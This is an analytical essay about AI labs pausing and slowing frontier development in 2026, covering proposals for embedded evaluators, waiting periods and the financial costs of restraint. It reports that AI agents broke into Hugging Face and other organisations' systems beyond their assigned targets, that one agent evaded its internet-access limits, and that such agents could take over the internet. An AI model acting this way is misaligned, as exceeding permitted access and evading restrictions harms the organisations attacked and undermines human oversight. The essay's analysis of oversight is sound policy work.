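On 21 July, OpenAI announced that during a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's cases dated from May, and the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model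 by at least 6 weeks* reports that the break-ins have had no significant consequences so far. The Hugging Face case stood out because a large group of agents worked together to attack targets nobody had asked them to attack.

### What stopped and what carried on

The break-in seems to have changed Altman's mind about slowing down. In 2023 he criticised the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, because he thought it missed most of the technical detail. According to the Russian edition of Inc., he said on a podcast in July 2026 that AI progress might have to slow so that society could prepare, and that no earlier incident had affected him as strongly as the break-in. He said the hard part was slowing down without shutting out smaller competitors or making it look as if the leading labs were colluding.

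OpenAI first paused training one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. In August it gave details of a wider two-week pause (Kahn, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that pause covered only reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, though the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Around the same time, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

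OpenAI began a stricter pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access, and that OpenAI would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By mid-November it had arranged for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run, so large-scale training had presumably resumed or was about to.

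On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. A company makes a real sacrifice when it holds back a nearly finished model while its rivals release theirs. But OpenAI found this problem itself, so the case doesn't show that it would do the same if an outside auditor raised the concerns.

| When | Company | What stopped | What carried on | How long | Main reason |
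|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Product launches | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Other training | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
| September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Safety and security |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Releases of other models | Open-ended | Agents evading restrictions |
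| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of earlier models | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic | Start of its next large training run | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Existing models stay on sale | Until it detects misuse better | Misuse |

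Most of these pauses followed a failure by the company that paused. A lab whose models have just broken into another company has self-interested reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, nervous customers and the fear of another break-in. The main exception is the delay to Anthropic's next training run, which Amodei says was not prompted by any incident or specific threat.

Rivals did not visibly follow OpenAI's September pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That site is not a strong source, but release dates are easy to check. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Release dates are weak evidence of whether a lab has slowed down, because labs train models well before releasing them. Google could have delayed a training run in October without anyone outside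 noticing.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's August and September pauses. He argued for slowing down because recursive self-improvement had begun to speed up progress, and because he feared that agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He asked every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

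His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company takes in a team of evaluators, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
2. **Coordination within democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
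3. **Coordination with rival states.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step was a commitment, which Anthropic made without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic did not promise in the essay to train its models more slowly. Evaluators alone don't slow a lab down, but they could make a later agreement to slow down more durable, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

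Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving independent evaluators access, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk backed Amodei too. In an open letter six days later, evaluators counted posts by Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as calls to embed evaluators.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied the industry had no need for a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own delay. Coordination would be unnecessary if every company held back whenever its own tests looked bad, but the two-lab example gives little reason to expect that the least worried company would do so.

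Altman and Amodei also agreed on less than it seemed. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, shared incident-reporting rules, and a way to fit national and international standards together. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI hopes this system will help solve alignment, and wants people to stay involved. But Amodei's first reason for slowing down was AI that speeds up AI research. The two companies could therefore both support pacing and still disagree about whether OpenAI should build such a system.

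### What would make evaluators independent

A company can give an evaluator a desk and still control what the evaluator sees or publishes. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, set out five conditions:

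- **Independence.** AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and never make its pay depend on its findings. The evaluator has the final say over what it writes.
- **Several evaluators.** Each company admits more than one organisation, with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may remove sensitive material, but only for narrow reasons and within a time limit.
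- **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish an unwelcome finding with a lawsuit, and the evaluator knows that its funding will continue.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior staff doing the same job would see, and can talk to employees one to one.

Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which carry out this kind of evaluation and would probably get more work if it spread. But their own conditions would stop them from selling other services to the same labs. The signatories acknowledge that embedded evaluators can't replace other kinds of oversight. An evaluator can report that a lab has broken a promise, but the five conditions don't give the evaluator power to stop a training run.

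Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which had just asked the industry to slow down. It is also an early sign of what access can reveal, since outsiders could hardly have worked it out from the models Anthropic sells.

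### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining* for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said the company would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

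Most of the engineers Anthropic moved to safety and security had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning or running finished models, Mynavi News reports. The company now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computers that few employees can access, and is reviewing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time.

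Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, only three weeks after updating Mythos and Fable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the setbacks in launching models "costly delays".

The 14-day wait delays the use of a new model in capability research, not its training. Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model on 1 March. Without a wait, its researchers can use the model the next day to write code and design experiments for its successor. Under Anthropic's trial rule, they have to use older models for this until 15 March. Under the law Amodei proposes, they would have to wait until 30 April or 30 May, and a government agency could extend the period. If the lab finished a new frontier model every four months, the 14-day rule would keep the newest one out of capability research about 12% of the time,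 compared with 50% to 75% for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. It would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. The exemption for safety and security work is sensible but creates a loophole. For example, a better method for finding errors in training data could improve both safety and capabilities, and during the trial Anthropic itself decides whether such work is exempt.

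The wait is one of five principles Amodei wants Congress to adopt. The table compares each with the closest step Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's closest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train, use internally or release a new frontier model, and disclosure of serious incidents | Risk Reports every few months |
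| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or a licensed outsider, with power to block training, internal use or release | Outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Evaluators have started work |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days | A trial wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past a capability threshold without matching safety and security | The six-week delay |

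He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules.

### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limit could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new capability threshold.

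The test for the first threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, which has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in an essay on 22 November that developers should agree on the necessary monitoring improvements before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, although this is commercially sensitive. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and asked other labs to make the same commitment.

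The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that a limit that can rise doesn't restrict anyone until somebody sets its first value. But the monitoring test could become a real restriction if labs agreed on a pass mark and someone other than the developer judged the results. Publishing perplexity figures is a more definite step, and it gives rivals information OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

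### How much time the steps would buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are so close together. Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this is probably a slight underestimate. They could both be right, because Amodei is measuring how much the delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives if research continues in the meantime. If so, Anthropic gives up a lot for very little extra time, and the delay is worthwhile mainly for the security and alignment work the company does during it.

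The waiting periods look better in the same model. A lab that kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that applied only to large jumps in capability would achieve less, since a lab could improve its models in many small steps.

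Lifland welcomes the waits, the evaluators and the mandatory tests, but thinks Amodei's plan is far too weak without an international agreement. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States couldn't slow down alone for that long without falling behind. Amodei is much more optimistic than Lifland about what an extra year or two could achieve, so they disagree mainly about how hard alignment is.

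The AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

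They also disagree about how to set a limit. Lifland prefers a law that caps the computing power companies spend on improving AI, while Amodei prefers one that blocks models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards. Lifland argues that the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials can't avoid contested judgements when they decide whether a model is safe enough. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated much better when everyone knew exactly where the threshold was. But a cap on computing power treats careful and careless labs alike, and gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

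thezvi supports Amodei on state laws and liability but doubts the assumption behind the whole plan, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He thinks this is mostly true of today's systems. He doesn't expect it to hold for superintelligence, and notes that Anthropic needs the assumption to justify staying in the race.

### Critics who see harm or self-interest

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan is dangerous because it relies on a regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the big labs to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei partly answers the complaint about officials, since he wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. As for newcomers,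 he says the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to an agency to define this, and until that happens a start-up can't know whether the rules would apply to it.

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public. One of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state ones, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei's position in November, that states should be free to go further, is harder to explain as a bid for protection, since a company seeking easy rules would want a single weak federal law. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, arguing that industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, and lose influence once the public cares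 about an issue, as it now does about AI.

Other critics, such as Reed Albergotti of Semafor, point to the companies' finances. He has argued that a slower race could make it easier for labs to show investors how they will become profitable, because each new generation of models costs more than the last. But motives are a poor guide to who is right, since opponents of a slowdown can have a financial interest too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, and fewer training runs would mean fewer orders for chips.

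*Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's piece in Tech Trenches, makes the more damaging point that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also already told prospective shareholders about the delay, in a filing on 26 October that said it had recently put off pretraining "for more than a month" to better protect the model's weights. The filing described the delay as a risk to the business, and Amodei's essay later presented it as a sign of leadership.

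The filing is also the best outside evidence that the delay is real because, as the same critic concedes, a company takes a legal risk if it makes a false statement to investors. The filing doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November, or whether January will bring more than a formal check. An embedded evaluator who had seen the original schedule could answer the first question by publishing the dates.

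Anthropic answers the charge of self-interest by pointing to its record. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes his claim that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or that circumstances leave it no choice.

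### Restraint without assurance

Every slowdown of 2026 was unilateral, so none shows directly how much more a lab would slow down if it knew that its rivals were slowing down too. The companies' proposals give some indication. Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait by itself but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. This fits a stag hunt, in which a lab will make a larger sacrifice if others make it too. But a company might also ask for strict rules because it doesn't expect to get them, and only a law or an agreement with a start date would show which explanation is right.

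The labs mostly held back too briefly to lose their competitive position. The pauses of known length lasted between two and about six weeks, while the leading labs are up to a few months apart. These pauses resemble the trial slowdown by the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Such a trial works only if the rival notices it, and the labs can see very little of each other's work. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he said, according to TheWrap. He described the labs as racing "in the fog of war". Anthropic made its decision within about a month of OpenAI's September pause, so it could have been a response. But the reasons Anthropic gave concern its own security and alignment, and if it did mean to reciprocate, OpenAI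 had no way to tell.

Embedded evaluators spread much faster than delays did. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, Altman agreed at once, the White House accord later that month called for outside checks, and OpenAI signed up four outside groups in November. So the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes worked for a practice that barely reduces a lab's lead and that everyone can see. There is no sign yet that it works for a practice that reduces the lead substantially and that rivals can't observe, although they have had only a few weeks to respond to Anthropic's delay.

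Anthropic will have to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. A second six-week delay would be harder to accept than the first, because it would use up more of a short lead and the company would still not know what OpenAI and Google were training.

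## What restraint costs developers and investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering. US law required the company to describe whatever could seriously hurt the business, which makes the prospectus a more sober guide than the company's essays to what caution might cost. But lawyers also list many remote dangers in these documents, so including a risk doesn't mean the company expects it to happen.

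### What Anthropic told investors

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (KSAT, 2026) reports that Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to describe risks. The company warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic admits people inside the company share this concern. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else.

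Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's business. That risk gives it a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safety, as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island.

Anthropic also admitted that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026; "thezvi" in earlier sections) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its research only if the whole industry does. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed a training run. The company seems willing to accept a delay of some weeks on its own, but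 not to lose its place among the leading developers.

Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to automate its research. Yet Anthropic warned in the same filing that this process could pass flaws from one model to the next in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, which would slow the automation he is asking shareholders to fund. If the waiting period applied to every lab, it would slow his rivals too, which may be why he is willing to propose it.

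### How computing contracts turn delay into a cost

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over future years, regardless of the company's sales. Labs have to book much of this capacity years ahead, but most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models each month. Anthropic warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

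Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they count different things:

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements with suppliers |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | The same, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $807 billion | A newspaper's count that includes conditional deals |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases in the updated prospectus of 2 November |

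The two lower figures come from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, the third from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and the last from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An earlier, confidential draft gave a total of at least $518 billion. About 80% of that could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

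Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power through 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the rate will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected it to do in December 2026. At that rate, the payments for a six-week delay would total about $4.3 billion.

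Anthropic owes SpaceX the same fee whether or not it trains a new model, so the fee is not part of the cost of a six-week training delay. The delay costs Anthropic whatever it would have earned by releasing the new model sooner, minus whatever it earns from the chips in the meantime.

Developers can earn a lot from the chips in the meantime. Anthropic uses one pool of computing power for both research and customers, and customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers. Chips that aren't training a model can serve some of the customers waiting, or run safety experiments.

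Anthropic would lose more later if its next model reached the market six weeks late. Its revenue was about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If selling only older models reduced that by 10% for six weeks, the company would lose about $0.8 billion. The 10% is a guess, and the loss would be greater if customers left for good.

A slowdown of a year or two poses a greater financial risk. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about half from its third-quarter pace just to pay for them. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter alone, so such growth is plausible, but a lab that stopped advancing while rivals took its customers would be in serious financial trouble.

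For now, Anthropic can easily afford a delay of several weeks. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it expected about $105 billion more from the share offering and a private sale to suppliers. The total is more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. If Amodei decides in January that the safeguards aren't ready but starts anyway, he can't plausibly blame the computing bill.

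OpenAI's commitments were even larger relative to its sales in the last comparable figures, which are a year old. *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate* (Chivers, 2025) compares $500 billion of infrastructure spending with $13 billion of annual revenue. Chivers describes the $500 billion as already spent, but most of it must be planned. A few weeks later, Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

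The cloud companies have more to fall back on. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have other large businesses, and each spent roughly a fifth of its 2025 revenue on buildings and equipment. But they and their competitors now depend on payments from the labs. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future sales. ServerNews' *Oracle опровергла сообщения о задержке строительства ИИ ЦОД для OpenAI* reports that Oracle had orders of more than $450 billion in 2025, mostly connected with OpenAI. If OpenAI slowed its growth enough to cut its orders, these companies would lose sales they had told investors to expect.

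### Other things a slower lab can lose

Developers that hold back can lose some of their lead over open models, which anyone can download. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. If all the closed labs delayed by six weeks and the makers of open models didn't slow down, that gap would shrink by about a third. A short lead also limits what labs can charge, since customers can wait for a cheaper version.

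A developer that holds back new models can lose customers to its rivals. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Its quarterly growth fell from 145% to about 45% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz blames partly on a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. Many customers pay by usage, so they can move some of their work to a rival without cancelling anything.

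A lab that stops training the strongest models may lose researchers who want to work on them, though others may stay because it was willing to stop. Nobody has published numbers that show which group is larger.

Restraint can lower a lab's share price. Labs pay staff partly in shares and raise money by selling more of them, so a lower price makes both more expensive, even if the lab always pays its bills.

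A lab would suffer most of these losses only if its rivals kept going. Slowing down together would protect the labs from losing customers to each other. Their existing models would stay competitive for longer, and each lab could spend less on research, which uses most of Anthropic's computing power. But they would still have to pay their fixed bills, including those from contracts they signed on the assumption that the whole market would keep growing.

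### Who may accept such losses

Directors of an ordinary American company are supposed to serve its shareholders, but courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision. A board can delay a product because it fears lawsuits or a ruined reputation. It would be in a weaker legal position if it said it was giving up shareholders' money purely to benefit strangers.

A *public benefit corporation* has more freedom. Delaware law, under which Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are incorporated, requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Axios expected that the duty to balance these interests might lead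 some investors to pay less for the shares.

The law lets these directors slow down but hardly forces them to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is racing recklessly can't sue under this rule.

Control at Anthropic is divided between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders meant to protect the company's mission. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explained in 2023 that the people choosing the board would have a limited financial interest in the company's success. The seven co-founders share one special share with 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will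 run the company only after enough founders have left. He sees the Trust as a sound governance body, but not one designed around AI safety.

Anthropic's new shareholders can't vote Amodei out, whether for being too cautious or too reckless. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of its votes, and Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's. Shareholders therefore can't vote out the people who control these three companies, which answers part of the objection to Katja Grace's argument that a few company heads could simply agree to stop. Staff, lenders and suppliers can still put pressure on them.

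A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has appointed the operating company's directors and can remove them. It held about 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee can halt a release. As written, this duty is stronger than the one Anthropic's directors have. But the Foundation funds its charitable work from its stake, so it also loses money when OpenAI's value falls.

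### When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors' legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public.

The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five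 days, the board agreed to bring Altman back, and most of its members left.

Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, had reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Her position made sense under the charter, but the staff's threat to leave undermined it. If they had rebuilt the same systems at Microsoft, the board would have destroyed OpenAI without making anyone safer.

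Altman's dismissal was not a test of a safety pause. A law firm that reviewed it found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later accused Altman of withholding information from the board and giving it inaccurate accounts of safety processes. The directors explained little at the time, and staff might have reacted differently to clear evidence that a model was dangerous.

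The crisis is still a warning for Anthropic's Trust, because a board that wants to stop a profitable project needs enough of the staff on its side before it acts. The board's position would also be much stronger if the obvious new employer for those staff were bound by the same limits, since they could then no longer continue the work by moving there.

### What investors say, and what they could ask for

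Investors have said little in public about whether labs should slow down, and those who have spoken disagree. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, signed the open letter that year asking for a six-month pause. When the investment firm ICONIQ led a later round, one of its partners praised Anthropic's values and trustworthy product, according to Anthropic (2025). That praise is compatible with slowing down, but ICONIQ didn't offer to accept lower returns.

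Many of the largest investors also sell to the labs. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. A slowdown could reduce both the value of these investors' shares and their sales to the labs.

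Investors can get a lab to change even its basic structure. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, on terms that would have cut the investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. An investor could likewise make funding depend on embedded evaluators, disclosure of planned training dates, or a delay whenever an auditor finds a serious fault. Lenders and suppliers could agree to postpone the payments a lab owes them during such a delay. However, Anthropic has recently raised enough money that it could turn down investors who set these conditions.

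Shareholders of listed companies can mostly only make requests of management. In 2024, a trade union federation's proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI won 37.5% of the vote at the company's annual meeting. That was high for a proposal that management opposed, but the proposal was only for disclosure, not for slowing anything down.

### Why an index fund might want a slower race

A fund that owns shares in almost every company has different interests from somebody who owns only one AI lab. In a 2020 argument about climate change, the legal scholar Madison Condon said that such a fund may gain when an oil company pollutes less, even if that company's profits fall, because the fund also owns the businesses that pollution harms.

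In an invented example, an AI lab worth $1.5 trillion slows down alone and loses $50 billion in value, of which its rivals gain $40 billion. The delay takes 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all companies, which together are worth $100 trillion.

| Effect | Investor with 1% of this lab only | Fund with 1% of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Business moves to rivals or disappears | −$500 million | −$100 million |
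| Catastrophe becomes less likely | +$15 million | +$1 billion |
| Total | −$485 million | +$900 million |

To break even, the fund needs the delay to lower the risk by 0.01 points, while the investor in the single lab needs it to fall by more than three points.

Index funds are unlikely to lead a campaign for restraint. Their managers compete on low fees, so they have little money for judging whether an AI model is safe, and a fund that paid for a campaign would share the benefit with all other funds. Index funds also own shares in Nvidia, which could lose value if AI developers showed restraint, and they could not outvote the founders at Anthropic.

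Employees are at the opposite extreme, since many have most of their wealth in one company. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The rest are restricted for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and the founders' shares for up to a year. In January, when Anthropic decides whether to start its delayed training run, many of the people advising Amodei will therefore still be unable to sell much of what they own.

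Once employees can sell their shares, resigning over safety may become easier, because someone who has already turned shares into a house and savings has much less to lose. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the suspicion that they are racing to get rich. They still have some financial incentive to race, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth more.

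### How the market reacted

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares were at one point up 7.83% at $99.07, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie steigt* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, gives nearly the same figures. The previous closing price was therefore about $92, compared with $83 in the offering and $111.50 in the first public trade.

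The rise in the share price doesn't show whether investors liked the delay. The prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier, so they may have been reacting to the rest of the essay or to something else. A newly listed share also often moves by several percent in a day. Still, the rise counts against the idea that shareholders would immediately punish any lab that announced a short delay.

If investors expect a slowdown to reduce spending on chips and data centres, the companies that sell them may lose more than the lab that slows down. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had postponed some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle's shares fell by nearly 5% and those of four chip companies by 3% to 6%, according to cash.ch's *Oracle verschiebt Termine für KI-Projekt*. Oracle denied the report, and investors were already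 nervous about its debt.

### Does safety pay for itself?

Labs would not need an agreement to be cautious if caution made them richer, and in some ways it might. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can understand and control. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model it considered too dangerous, and *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that the decision could benefit the company. A reputation for care may also attract staff, and a lab that avoids a break-in like the one at Hugging Face avoids the lawsuits that follow.

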